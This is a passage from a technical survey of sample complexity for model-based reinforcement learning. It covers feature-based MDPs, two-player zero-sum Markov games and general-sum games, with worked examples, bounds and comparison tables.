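The power γ makes the equation nonlinear, so the one-step variances no longer add up to the variance of a single total. Bahrami and colleagues therefore multiply the largest one-step error by H_γ, as in the older analyses of discounted reward. As β tends to 0, their bound for the action-values becomes H_γ⁴/ε² samples per pair, which is H_γ times the minimax rate for the mean. Even a perfect substitute for the total-variance bound could remove only powers of H_γ, because the exponential also appears in the lower bound.

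The gap is wider for policies. The learned policy depends on the samples, and the proof handles this either with a union bound over all A^S policies, which adds a factor of about S, or with the loss bound for greedy policies, which adds a factor of H_γ². Without discounting, the power γ disappears and the equation for e^(−βV) becomes linear. Essakine and Vernade used this in 2026 for finite-horizon problems, where the learner collects samples along trajectories, and obtained the same kind of exponential, with H in place of H_γ.

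### Fewer samples when pairs share features

The factor SA in the rates for the mean reflects the assumption that samples from one state-action pair carry no information about another. Cui and Yang (2020), in *Is Plug-in Solver Sample-Efficient for Feature-based Reinforcement Learning?*, study problems where they do. Each pair has a known list of K features φ_k(s, a), and the transition probabilities are

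P(s′ | s, a) = Σ φ_k(s, a) ψ_k(s′), with the sum running over the K features,

where the functions ψ_k are unknown. The model then has KS unknown numbers instead of S²A.

Under the anchor-state assumption, each state-action pair's feature vector is a weighted average of the feature vectors of K pairs, called anchors, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Each pair's row of the transition model is then an average of the anchors' rows with the same weights, so the learner samples only the anchors and fills in the other rows by averaging.

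Suppose the machine has a dial with 1,000 settings from gentle to hard, and the breakdown probability rises linearly with the setting. Halfway along the dial, the transition probabilities are the average of those for gentle and hard running. The operator only needs to sample three anchors (gentle running, hard running, and any action in the broken state) and can skip the other 998 settings.

Cui and Yang prove that the plug-in method finds an ε-optimal policy with a total of order

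K H_γ³ log(K H_γ/δ)/ε²

samples for ε up to √H_γ, if the planner is exact. This matches a lower bound by Yang and Wang up to logarithms, and it does not depend on the number of states or actions. In the problem with a million states, ten actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, a hundred anchors would reduce the rate from ten billion samples to 100,000.

Samples from one anchor affect rows throughout the model, so freezing a state no longer separates the values from its samples. Cui and Yang instead replace the anchor's estimated row with the true one and add u times each pair's weight on that anchor to the pair's reward. With the right u, this restores the values of the empirical MDP. One number per anchor is enough because the anchor's samples affect every Bellman equation only through a single average. The proof then uses a grid over u. Cui and Yang leave the range from √H_γ to H_γ open and note that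 applying the reward perturbation of Li and colleagues directly would bring log(SA) back into the bound.

For finite horizons with the same transitions at every step, they have to adjust u separately for each step. They use a total of order KH⁴/ε² samples in the worst case, and conjecture that KH³/ε² is enough.

The guarantee is sensitive to errors in the features. If each true row is within total variation distance ξ of a linear model, the bound on the loss grows by 16√ξ H_γ². At γ = 0.9, ξ = 10⁻⁶ adds 1.6 to the bound, when values range from 0 to 10.

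Without anchors, some weights are negative, and the estimated probabilities can be negative too. Cui and Yang show that for some true models this happens with probability above one third, even for large samples. The estimated model is then not an MDP and may have no optimal policy, so different planners can return very different policies. Value iteration still works if the learner stops it after about H_γ rounds. The number of samples needed grows with K/ε², with a polynomial in H_γ, and with the square of the largest sum of absolute weights for any pair.

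## Solving an estimated two-player zero-sum game

A learner with an opponent can estimate the transitions exactly as before, but the planner must now return a policy for each player that does well against the other player's best reply. If both players learn directly from samples, each faces an environment that changes whenever the other improves, so convergence proofs for single-agent methods no longer apply. The plug-in method avoids this difficulty because the planner computes both policies after sampling ends. The method needs about as many samples as in an MDP of the same size if the players take turns, but it has to sample every combination of their actions if they move at the same time.

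### Turn-based games and best responses

In a turn-based zero-sum game, each state belongs to one player, who chooses the action there. The maximizer wants the total discounted reward to be high, and the minimizer wants it to be low. The equilibrium value V⋆(s) is the maximum of Q⋆(s, a) over actions a if s belongs to the maximizer, and the minimum if it belongs to the minimizer. Both players have deterministic equilibrium policies, and the learner has SA state-action pairs to sample, as in an MDP. Since an MDP is a turn-based game in which the minimizer owns no states, the MDP lower bound of order SA H_γ³/ε² also applies to these games.

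Let V^(μ,ν) be the value when the maximizer follows μ and the minimizer follows ν. Once μ is fixed, the minimizer faces an ordinary MDP, and an optimal policy in that MDP is a best response to μ. Let V^(μ,⋆) be the value of μ against a best response. The policy μ is ε-optimal if V^(μ,⋆) is at least V⋆ − ε in every state. Similarly, the minimizer's policy ν is ε-optimal if its value against a best response is at most V⋆ + ε in every state. Two ε-optimal policies together form a 2ε-NE.

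Suppose a rival repairs the operator's machine and wants the operator to earn as little as possible. A quick repair makes the machine work again at the next step, while a slow one succeeds with probability ½ at each step. Always running the machine hard is worth 8.47 from the working state if repairs are quick, but the rival's best response is to repair slowly, which reduces its value to 7.53. Gentle running is worth 8 whatever the rival does, so the equilibrium is gentle running and slow repairs.

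### Variance reduction for two players

In *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity*, Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2019) adapted their variance-reduced value iteration from MDPs to these games. The resulting model-free method was the first to reach the minimax rate.

The single-agent proof bounds the errors along trajectories of the optimal policy. This works because the algorithm always picks the action with the highest estimated value, so replacing its choice with the optimal policy's choice cannot raise the estimate. In a game, replacing the algorithm's choices with equilibrium choices can lower the estimate in the maximizer's states and raise it in the minimizer's, so the argument fails. The learner could instead alternate between the players, solving an MDP for one while the other's policy stays fixed. But under the best analysis of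 that approach, the learner must solve on the order of H_γ MDPs, each requiring its own samples.

Sidford and colleagues compute the two policies separately. For the minimizer, the algorithm turns the single-agent method upside down. The values v start at H_γ and only ever fall, safety margins keep them above V⋆, and the algorithm maintains a policy π for which

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ(Pv)(s, a)

holds for the action a = π(s) in the minimizer's states and for every action a in the maximizer's states. No maximizer can then earn more than v against π, so π is ε-optimal once v is within ε of V⋆. To find the maximizer's policy, the learner swaps the players' roles and replaces each reward r with 1 − r.

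It remains to show that v gets close to V⋆ quickly enough. The proof does this by constructing a policy pair that may change from step to step and whose value is at most V⋆. The gap between v and this pair's value shrinks by a factor of γ in each iteration, apart from the new sampling error. A version of the total-variance bound for such time-dependent policies then limits the accumulated error to about √(H_γ³/m), where m is the number of samples per pair in the large batch.

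The algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy for each player with a total of SA H_γ³/ε² samples, up to powers of logarithms, for ε below 1. Its running time and memory match those of the single-agent version, up to logarithms. Games may still be computationally harder to solve than MDPs. Linear programming solves MDPs in polynomial time, but in 2019 researchers did not know whether turn-based games could also be solved in polynomial time when the discount factor is part of the input.

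### The plug-in method when players take turns

For the plug-in method, Cui and Yang (2020), in *Minimax Sample Complexity for Turn-Based Stochastic Game*, extended the range of ε to H_γ. They bound the loss of the learned maximizer policy μ̂ by two evaluation errors:

V⋆ − V^(μ̂,⋆) ≤ (V^(μ⋆,ν₁) − V̂^(μ⋆,ν₁)) + (V̂^(μ̂,ν₂) − V^(μ̂,ν₂)).

Here ν₁ is the minimizer's best response to the equilibrium policy μ⋆ in the estimated game, and ν₂ is its best response to the learned policy μ̂ in the true game. In an MDP, the first bracket would contain only the optimal policy, which is fixed before sampling. In a game, both brackets depend on the samples, because ν₁ depends on the estimated game and ν₂ depends on μ̂.

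Cui and Yang freeze one state-action pair at a time, as Li and colleagues did for MDPs, and this works whichever player controls the state. As before, the policy can change abruptly between grid points when two actions have nearly equal values.

To prevent such near-ties, they also add a small random number to each reward, but their proof that this works is different. Raising the reward of one action by τ raises that action's equilibrium value by at least τ, and raises the value of any other action in the same state by at most γτ. The difference therefore grows by at least (1−γ)τ. The difference can be within w of zero only when τ lies in an interval no longer than 2wH_γ, and a random τ is unlikely to land there if w is small.

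If there is a gap between the best action and the rest, the nearest grid point gives exactly the same policy as the estimated game. The learned policy μ̂ therefore belongs to a finite list that does not depend on the frozen pair's samples. The proof needs another such list for ν₁, so it must also show that the perturbation creates a gap for best responses to μ⋆. The policy ν₂ needs no list because μ̂ and the true game determine it. The expansion of Li and colleagues then bounds both evaluation errors.

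With probability at least 1−δ, the equilibrium of the perturbed estimated game is an ε-approximate equilibrium of the true game if the total number of samples is at least a constant times

SA H_γ³ log(SA H_γ/(δε))/ε².

This bound holds for every ε up to H_γ. It has the same form as the one Li and colleagues proved for MDPs, so adding an opponent who takes turns does not change the rate.

Cui and Yang also asked when the learner recovers the equilibrium policies exactly. Suppose the best action in every state beats the next best by at least Δ. If every estimated action-value is off by less than Δ/2, the best action stays the same in every state. About H_γ³/Δ² samples per pair are enough for exact recovery, up to a logarithmic factor. They prove this for the unmodified plug-in method with Δ up to √H_γ, and for the perturbed one with Δ up to H_γ. In the repair game, the smallest gap is 0.06,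 between gentle and hard running, so the formula gives about 260,000 samples per pair. About a thousand would almost certainly be enough here, since the operator would choose wrongly only if it estimated the breakdown probability at about 0.15 or less instead of 0.2.

### When both players move at once

In a simultaneous-move game, the maximizer has A actions and the minimizer has B actions in every state, and each chooses without seeing the other's choice. The reward and the next state depend on the joint action (a, b). The plug-in method draws n next states for each of the SAB combinations of state and joint action, then solves the estimated game.

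In each state s, the action-values Q⋆(s, a, b) form a payoff matrix with A rows and B columns. The value of the state is the value of this matrix game, which is the highest expected payoff the maximizer can guarantee by randomizing over rows. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it is also the lowest expected payoff to which the minimizer can hold the maximizer by randomizing over columns.

Shapley's value iteration of 1953 uses these matrix values where ordinary value iteration uses a maximum. In each round, the planner builds a matrix for each state with entries r(s, a, b) + γ(P̂V)(s, a, b), solves the matrix game by linear programming, and takes its value as the new V(s). If no entry changes by more than d, the value of the matrix game changes by at most d. Each round therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in an MDP, but the linear programs make each round slower.

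Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, proved the first guarantees for this method at the minimax rate in H_γ and ε. With a total of about

SAB H_γ³/ε²

samples, up to a logarithm, the action-values of the estimated game are within ε of Q⋆ for every joint action. The theorem covers ε up to √H_γ and any planner that solves the estimated game accurately enough. The proof freezes one state at a time, as Agarwal and colleagues did for MDPs. It inherits their minimum of about H_γ² samples per joint action, which is why the range stops at √H_γ.

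The theorem also bounds the true value V^(μ̂,ν̂) of the returned pair of policies, which is even closer to V⋆. However, a pair whose value is close to V⋆ may be far from an equilibrium. In the rock-paper-scissors game with γ = 0.9, for example, two players who always choose rock draw every round, so their policies have exactly the value of the game, 0, but either player could gain 10 by switching to paper.

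The learner can turn accurate values into equilibrium policies by solving a matrix game in each state with the estimated action-values as payoffs. As with greedy policies in an MDP, a small loss can recur at every step. If the action-values are off by at most e, the resulting policies form a 4H_γe-NE. To guarantee an ε-NE this way, the learner needs about H_γ⁵/ε² samples per joint action. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the value error must be at most 0.025, which takes 1.6 million samples per joint action, compared with 1,000 for a value error of 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

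### Mixed policies and the smooth planner

To avoid the extra H_γ², the proof must use the planner's policies directly. It must then bound V^(μ̂,⋆), the true value of the learned policy μ̂ against a best response, which depends on all the probabilities in μ̂.

In a turn-based game, Cui and Yang could place μ̂ in a finite list of deterministic policies and use random rewards to keep it from changing between grid points. Neither step works with mixed policies. There is no finite list of them, because their probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1. And when a player mixes several actions in equilibrium, those actions must have equal value, so no perturbation of the rewards can create a gap between their values.

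The probabilities can also be very sensitive to the payoffs. Suppose the payoffs in a state with two actions per player are 5.001 when the players choose the same action and 4.999 otherwise. The maximizer then plays each action half the time. If one of the two payoffs of 5.001 rises to 5.003, the maximizer should play the action that can yield 5.003 only a third of the time. The value of the game changes by just about 0.0003.

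Zhang and colleagues rule out such jumps by assuming that the planner is smooth. This means there is a constant C such that, whenever the equilibrium action-values of two estimated games differ by at most d, the planner's policies for the two games differ by at most Cd in total variation distance in every state.

The proof uses the planner's smoothness to pass from a frozen game to the real one. Let μ̂_u be the planner's policy when state s is frozen at the value u. This policy does not depend on the samples from s, so Bernstein's inequality applies to V^(μ̂_u,⋆). If u is within d of V̂⋆(s), smoothness implies that μ̂_u and μ̂ differ by at most Cd, so their true values against best responses differ by at most CdH_γ². A grid of about (C+1)H_γ⁴ values of u makes this difference negligible. The theorem about the value of the game does not need a smooth planner, because freezing s at u changes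 V̂⋆ by at most d.

If a smooth planner solves the estimated game accurately enough, the policies it returns form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium after about H_γ³/ε² samples per joint action, again for ε up to √H_γ. The constant C appears only inside the logarithm, so even C = 10⁹ adds about 21 to it.

One way to make the planner smooth is to reward each player slightly for randomizing, for example in proportion to the entropy of its policy. With one player and two equally good actions, an exact planner may switch completely from one action to the other when the value of one changes by 0.001. An entropy bonus with weight 0.01 would shift the probabilities from 50% each to 52.5% and 47.5%. The bonus makes the policies slightly suboptimal, which counts towards the planning error.

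Cui and Yang objected that such a planner is computationally intractable. The objection is fair for another example in the 2020 paper, a weighted average over all mixed policies, but the entropy version requires much less computation. The planner can find the equilibrium values by Shapley's method and then solve one regularized matrix game per state, which has a unique solution that standard methods compute efficiently.

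For games with a fixed number of steps H, Chen and colleagues state a guarantee that doesn't require a smooth planner. If transitions may differ from step to step, about SABH⁴/ε² samples in total are enough to find an ε-NE for ε up to √H. As with a single agent, planning backwards keeps the later steps' policies independent of the current step's samples.

### Ten thousand joint actions or two hundred single ones

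The number of samples the plug-in method needs grows with the product AB. Zhang and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable if the learner does not know the rewards while it samples. If it does know them, their lower bound grows only with the sum A + B. With A = B = 100, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the plug-in method draws 1,000 samples for each of 10,000 joint actions, or ten million per state. The lower bound for known rewards is 200,000 samples per state, because A + B is only 200.

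The lower bound for known rewards follows from the single-agent one. In a game where only the player with more actions affects the outcome, finding an equilibrium means solving that player's MDP, which takes about S max(A, B) H_γ³/ε² samples if the MDP is hard. Since max(A, B) ≥ (A + B)/2, the lower bound is of order S(A + B)H_γ³/ε².

The lower bound's dependence on A + B is hard to strengthen to AB because the value of a matrix game depends little on any single entry. If both players choose uniformly among 100 actions, each joint action has probability 1/10,000, so changing its payoff by 1 moves the average payoff by only 0.0001. Making one of the maximizer's actions better against every reply requires changing all 100 entries in its row, and there are only 100 rows. The usual proof therefore has about 100 alternatives per state for the learner to distinguish, rather than 10,000. Zhang and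 colleagues also cite work by Fearnley and Savani on matrix games with k actions per player, where a learner that can look up individual payoffs can find an ε-NE from about k log k/ε² of the k² payoffs. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound could not be improved, and later methods with adaptive sampling attained its A + B dependence.

Under reward-agnostic sampling, the learner receives the rewards only after it has finished sampling. A proof can therefore use rewards that single out one joint action. Each joint action leads to its own state, which yields a reward at every step until the process stops. The table gives the payoffs for two actions per player once the rewards are known, with γ = 0.9.

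| | Minimizer plays b₁ | Minimizer plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer plays a₁ | 4.52 | 3.69 |
| Maximizer plays a₂ | 4.33 | 4.15 or 4.74 |

The uncertain payoff is 4.15 if the process continues with probability 0.87 after (a₂, b₂), and 4.74 if that probability is 0.90. In the first case, the unique equilibrium is for the players to choose a₂ and b₂ with certainty. In the second, b₂ is a poor reply to a₂, so the players randomize and reach (a₂, b₂) only about 11% of the time. To return good policies, a learner must therefore determine which probability is correct.

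The payoff of 3.69 is low only because (a₁, b₂) gives a reward of 0.78 per step instead of 1. Before the learner sees this reward, it has no reason to sample (a₂, b₂) more than other joint actions. With A and B actions, the rewards can single out any of A(B − 1) joint actions in this way, so the learner must sample each of them about H_γ³ log(1/δ)/ε² times. The total is of order SAB H_γ³ log(1/δ)/ε², even if the learner chooses its queries adaptively. The bound holds for δ below 1/16 and for ε up to a small constant times H_γ, and it applies both to estimating the value and to finding policies. Most states in the construction offer only one joint action, so SAB here stands for the number of pairs of a state and a joint action.

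For reward-agnostic sampling, the plug-in method is thus optimal up to logarithmic factors for ε up to √H_γ. When the goal is to find policies, this result assumes a smooth planner. As with a single agent, the same samples can also be used for M reward functions that do not depend on the samples, which adds only log M to the logarithm.

With known rewards, the plug-in method can be far from optimal. It exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about AB/(A + B), which is roughly the smaller of the two action counts, so it is minimax optimal only if one player has few actions. Zhang and colleagues write that it is enough for one player to have many more actions than the other, but with A = 10,000 and B = 100, the method still uses about 99 times as many samples as the lower bound. When B = 1, the game is an MDP and the two lower bounds have the same order, so knowing the rewards in advance makes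 no such difference for a single agent.

### Do the sharp logarithms extend to games?

The table leaves out constants. "Samples" means samples per state-action pair in turn-based games and per joint action in simultaneous-move games.

| Result | Game | Guarantee | Samples, without logarithms | ε up to | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance reduction, Sidford and colleagues, 2019 | Turn-based | Policies | H_γ³/ε² | 1 | Several factors |
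| Perturbed plug-in, Cui and Yang, 2020 | Turn-based | Policies | H_γ³/ε² | H_γ | log(SA H_γ/(δε)) |
| Plug-in, Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | Simultaneous | Value | H_γ³/ε² | √H_γ | log(SAB H_γ/δ) |
| Plug-in and a matrix game per state, Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | Simultaneous | Policies | H_γ⁵/ε² | H_γ | log(SAB H_γ/δ) |
| Plug-in with a smooth planner, Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | Simultaneous | Policies | H_γ³/ε² | √H_γ | log((C+1)SAB H_γ/δ) |

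None of these results has the sharp logarithmic factor from the single-agent case, which would become log(SA/δ) in turn-based games and log(SAB/δ) in simultaneous-move games. Chen and colleagues' finite-horizon guarantee has the number of samples inside its logarithm, and in their November 2026 monograph they describe adaptive methods for zero-sum games as optimal only up to logarithmic factors. The lower bounds of Zhang and colleagues contain log(1/δ), so it is unclear whether log(SAB/δ) is the right target. For S = 1,000, A = B = 100 and δ = 0.01, log(1/δ) is 4.6 and log(SAB/δ) is 20.7.

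Zurek and Chen's 2026 proof for the single-agent case suggests what a sharper result for games would need. The rest of this argument is inferred from that proof and is not a theorem in any of these papers.

Their residual bracketing relies on the value being monotone, meaning that if the value of a frozen state rises by d, the value of every other state rises by between 0 and d. This also holds in zero-sum games, because raising one payoff cannot hurt the maximizer or help the maximizer by more than the increase. The proof also separates the case where the planner needs a given action from the case where it does not. The same two cases cover turn-based games, because the player who owns the state either must use that action or has another optimal one. The bracketing inequality should therefore hold for turn-based games with log(SA/δ) and without perturbed rewards.

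With simultaneous moves, several actions can be active at once, so it is no longer enough to consider removing an action or keeping only that action. In rock-paper-scissors, all nine joint actions help determine the value of the game, and neither change preserves that value in general.

A possible way around this is to freeze the payoff of one joint action instead of the value of the whole state. This replaces the entry for (a, b) in state s with a number x. The resulting values do not depend on the samples from (s, a, b), and increasing x by d increases them by between 0 and d. Setting x to Q̂⋆(s, a, b) restores the values of the estimated game. The two-endpoint argument would then apply to each of the SAB triples (s, a, b), with log(SAB/δ) as the logarithmic term.

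The smooth planner may be unnecessary too. Let ν be a best response to μ̂ in the true game. Because μ̂ is optimal in the estimated game, it guarantees at least V̂⋆ there against every opponent, including ν. Hence

V̂⋆ ≤ r_(μ̂,ν) + γP̂_(μ̂,ν)V̂⋆,

where the subscripts denote averages over the two players' choices. Comparing this with the Bellman equation for V^(μ̂,ν) in the true game bounds V̂⋆ − V^(μ̂,⋆) by the accumulated one-step errors on V̂⋆ alone. Zurek and Chen's bound on the accumulated variance appears to need only this inequality, not the equality that holds in an MDP.

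If the details work out, the plug-in method would find an ε-NE using on the order of SAB H_γ³ log(SAB/δ)/ε² samples in total, for every ε up to H_γ and with any sufficiently accurate planner. The factor AB would remain because the method samples every joint action equally often.

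## Solving an estimated general-sum game

In a general-sum Markov game, each of m players has its own reward function, and the players' interests may conflict, agree, or do some of both. The learner can still draw n next states for every combination of state and joint action, and the planner can look for an equilibrium of the estimated game. However, the game may have several equilibria with different values, so there is no single correct value for the estimates to approach. Finding even one equilibrium may also take an impractical amount of time, however many samples the planner has.

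### Several equilibria with different values

Suppose two drivers meet at a junction, and each can go or stop. The table gives driver 1's reward first.

| | Driver 2 goes | Driver 2 stops |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 goes | 0, 0 | 1, 0.4 |
| Driver 1 stops | 0.4, 1 | 0.4, 0.4 |

In two of the game's equilibria, one driver always goes and the other always stops. In a third, each driver independently goes with probability 0.6, which makes going and stopping equally good for the other. If the drivers meet at every step and γ = 0.9, driver 1's value is 10 in the equilibrium where driver 1 always goes and 4 in the other two.

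In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can take its policy from a different equilibrium, and the two policies still form an equilibrium. This can fail in a general-sum game. At the junction, if each driver follows the equilibrium it prefers, both go and they crash at every step. The planner therefore has to choose one equilibrium and compute both drivers' policies for it.

All three are Markov perfect equilibria (MPE). In an MPE, each player's choice depends only on the current state, and no player can gain by deviating, whatever the starting state. The definition excludes strategies that depend on the history of play, such as tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the opponent's last move. Every finite discounted game has at least one MPE.

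Equilibrium values can also jump when the payoffs hardly change. Suppose two players each decide once whether to keep or break an agreement, with these action-values:

| | Player 2 keeps | Player 2 breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 5, 5 | 0, 5.01 |
| Player 1 breaks | 5.01, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to break it, with a value of 1 each. If the learner estimates the payoff for breaking it alone as 4.99 instead of 5.01, keeping the agreement becomes an equilibrium too, with a value of 5 each. In a zero-sum game, an error of 0.02 in the payoffs changes the value by at most 0.02, which is why each round of Shapley's value iteration shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ. Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan (2021) point out in *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum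 Markov games* that best responses in general-sum games do not have this contraction property.

Even exact action-values may not be enough to recover the policies. In 2006, Zinkevich and co-authors constructed a turn-based game with two states whose only MPE requires randomization. A player randomizes only between actions of equal value, so the action-values do not determine the equilibrium probabilities.

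The guarantee for the plug-in method therefore limits how much a player can gain by deviating, but it does not determine the equilibrium's value. In the agreement example, keeping the agreement is a 0.01-NE of the true game, but its value is 4 higher than that of the only exact equilibrium. Subramanian and colleagues proved that in a zero-sum game, neither player's value in an ε-NE can fall more than ε below its equilibrium value. They did not know whether the policies learned in a general-sum game always have values close to those of some exact equilibrium. The agreement example shows that the difference can be far larger than ε.

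### Coordinated policies

Suppose a traffic light picks one driver at random at each step, shows that driver green and shows the other red. Each driver then earns 0.7 per step on average, compared with 0.4 in the Nash equilibrium where they randomize independently. Neither driver has a reason to disobey the light, because a driver who sees red would crash by going and a driver who sees green would lose 0.6 by stopping.

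A joint policy draws a joint action in each state and recommends to each player its own part. In a correlated equilibrium (CE), no player gains by disobeying after seeing its recommendation. In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), no player gains by deciding beforehand to ignore the recommendations and act independently. In an ε-CCE, no player gains more than ε this way. Every Nash equilibrium is a CE whose recommendations are independent across players, and every CE is a CCE.

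In a one-shot game with two actions per player, CE and CCE are the same, because switching to a fixed action changes a player's behaviour only when the light recommends the other action. With three actions they can differ. Suppose the drivers can also reverse, which earns nothing and leaves the junction clear, and the light signals both to reverse on 10% of steps. A driver who obeys earns 0.63 on average, while always going would earn 0.55 and always stopping 0.4, so the policy is a CCE. It is not a CE, because a driver who sees the signal to reverse knows that the junction is clear and would earn more by going.

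### From the estimated game to the true one

Let π̂ be an equilibrium of the estimated game. For player i, let V_i be the value of π̂ in the true game, and let V_i^⋆ be the most that i could earn there if the others kept to π̂. Let V̂_i and V̂_i^⋆ be the same quantities in the estimated game. The player's gain from deviating in the true game is

V_i^⋆ − V_i = (V_i^⋆ − V̂_i^⋆) + (V̂_i^⋆ − V̂_i) + (V̂_i − V_i).

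The middle bracket is zero because no player can gain by deviating from an equilibrium of the estimated game. If the planner is inexact, the bracket is at most the planner's tolerance.

The other two brackets compare values in MDPs. Once the other players' policies are fixed, player i faces an ordinary MDP in each game, with rewards and transitions averaged over the others' actions. Let Δ_i be the largest one-step error |(P̂ − P)V̂_i| over all states and joint actions. Averaging over the others' actions cannot increase this maximum, so the simulation identity bounds the last bracket by γH_γΔ_i.

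The first bracket compares the optimal values of the two MDPs. For an exact equilibrium, V̂_i^⋆ equals V̂_i. It satisfies the true MDP's Bellman equation with an error of at most γΔ_i, so it is within γH_γΔ_i of the true optimal values. Adding the brackets gives

V_i^⋆ − V_i ≤ 2γH_γΔ_i.

An exact equilibrium of the estimated game is therefore an approximate equilibrium of the true one, whichever equilibrium the planner returns. The same split works for a CCE, but V̂_i^⋆ may then be lower than V̂_i, so the proof must bound the one-step errors on both.

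Subramanian and colleagues, who proved this inequality for MPEs, also allow for errors in the rewards. They tested it on a two-player game with three states and two actions per player, at γ = 0.9. The approximate game had rewards off by up to 0.01 and transition probabilities off by up to 0.05. When the players followed an equilibrium of this approximate game in the true one, one player could gain 0.053 by deviating and the other 0.028. The bounds were 0.34 and 0.30, about 6 and 11 times the actual gains.

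### Sample bounds on two scales

Game theorists often multiply discounted values by 1−γ to put them on the same scale as rewards. Subramanian and colleagues do this, and the figures above have been converted back to the scale where values range up to H_γ. An error of α on their scale is an error of ε = αH_γ on this one, so 1/α² becomes H_γ²/ε², which adds two powers of the horizon to their sample bounds. The bounds are given here per state and joint action, without constants or logarithms.

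| Bound | With normalized values | With ordinary values |
|---|---|---|
| From Hoeffding's inequality | H_γ⁴/α² | H_γ⁶/ε² |
| From Bernstein's inequality | H_γ/α² | H_γ³/ε² |

The first bound is larger by a factor of H_γ² than the H_γ⁴/ε² bound for evaluating a fixed policy with Hoeffding's inequality. The extra factor comes from a loss bound like the one for greedy policies. The second bound has the same form as the zero-sum rate and holds for the same range of ε, up to about √H_γ.

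For Subramanian and colleagues' three-state game, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the Hoeffding bound requires about 11 million samples for each state and joint action. The Bernstein bound has an unspecified constant, which they show must be at least 64. With a constant of 64, it requires about 833,000. They simulated the method 1,000 times with this smaller number of samples, and in most runs neither player could gain more than 0.001 by deviating.

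The proofs of both bounds have a gap, however. For each player, they apply a single-agent theorem to the MDP that the player faces when the others follow the learned policies. The theorem requires the MDP to be fixed before sampling, but this MDP depends on the samples because the others' policies were learned from them. Zhang and colleagues handled the same dependence in zero-sum games by assuming a smooth planner. A smooth planner is harder to obtain when a game has several equilibria, because a tiny change in the estimates can make a planner switch from one equilibrium to another.

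The inequality for the gain from deviating does not have this gap, and a cruder bound on Δ_i leads to a valid guarantee. The row-by-row bound from the single-agent analysis holds even for values that depend on the samples. Combining it with the inequality shows that

n ≥ 2γ²S H_γ⁴ log(2SA₁⋯A_m/δ)/ε²

samples per state and joint action are enough for an ε-NE, where A_i is player i's number of actions. This combined bound is not in the paper. For the three-state game it requires about 380,000 samples, fewer than either of the other two. But it grows with the number of states, and with a million states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, it exceeds ten billion samples per state and joint action. The paper's argument therefore does not establish the rate H_γ³/ε² for discounted general-sum games.

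Subramanian and colleagues also state a lower bound proportional to the product of the players' action counts, which would make the plug-in method's dependence on that product unavoidable. They attribute this bound to Zhang and colleagues, but the lower bound Zhang and colleagues give for known rewards grows only with the sum of the action counts.

### Finite horizons and the number of players

When a game lasts a fixed number of steps, the dependence on the samples is easier to handle. Suppose the transitions may differ from step to step, and the learner draws n samples for every combination of state, joint action and step. Chen and colleagues state that the plug-in method then finds an ε-NE or an ε-CCE, depending on which kind of equilibrium the planner computes, with probability at least 1−δ if n is at least a constant times

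H³ log(SHn A₁⋯A_m/δ)/ε².

The theorem covers ε up to √H. They credit it to Zhang and colleagues and to later work by Shi and co-authors.

As in zero-sum games, planning backwards keeps the later steps' policies independent of the current step's samples, so the planner does not need to be smooth. It may pick any equilibrium at each step, as long as the choice does not depend on samples from earlier steps.

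The total number of samples is of order SH⁴A₁⋯A_m/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The product A₁⋯A_m is the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of players. The table shows how the number of samples grows with the number of players for ten actions per player, 100 states, H = 10 and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Players | Joint actions | Samples per state and step | Total samples | Time at a million samples per second |
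|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100,000 | 100 million | 100 seconds |
| 5 | 100,000 | 100 million | 100 billion | 28 hours |
| 10 | 10 billion | 10 trillion | 10 quadrillion | 317 years |

The logarithm hardly matters in comparison, rising only from about 23 for two players to 41 for ten at δ = 0.01. Chen and colleagues call the growth in the product of the players' action counts the curse of multi-agency. Some adaptive algorithms need a number of samples that grows with the sum of those counts instead. For ten players with ten actions each, the sum is only 100.

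### When samples are enough but planning is hard

These theorems bound the number of samples and assume that the planner can find an equilibrium. In a general-sum game with one state, one step and known rewards, the learner has no transitions to estimate and needs no samples. Yet computing a Nash equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-hard, even with two players.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. In the standard example, End-of-Line, every node of a directed graph has at most one incoming and one outgoing edge. Given a node with an outgoing edge but no incoming one, the task is to find another node with exactly one edge. Such a node exists because the path from the given node must end. But the graph may have exponentially many nodes, and the input is a pair of small circuits that compute each node's predecessor and successor. A problem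 is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD. Nobody knows of a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem.

Finding an ε-NE is still PPAD-hard when ε must shrink polynomially as the game grows. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, report that the best polynomial-time algorithms guarantee an error of about 0.31 for two players and 0.5 for three. These guarantees are weak, since every choice of policies is a 1-NE on this scale. Deng and colleagues also prove that, if End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time, then for every ε below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm finds an ε-NE. More samples cannot make up for such errors, because the planner's tolerance adds directly to what a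 player can gain by deviating.

### Which equilibria a planner can compute

A CCE is much easier to compute. In a one-shot game, the planner can find one by linear programming. The unknowns are the probabilities of the joint actions, and there is one inequality for each player and each fixed action the player could switch to. For the two drivers, this means four unknowns and four inequalities, plus the requirement that the probabilities be nonnegative and sum to 1. In a finite-horizon game, the planner solves one such program for every state and step, working backwards from the last step. The planner can compute a CE in the same way, with more inequalities.

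Nash equilibria are also easy to compute in some finite-horizon games. In two-player zero-sum games, the planner solves a matrix game at each state and step. In turn-based games, even general-sum ones, the player who owns a state takes the action with the highest value, so no player needs to randomize.

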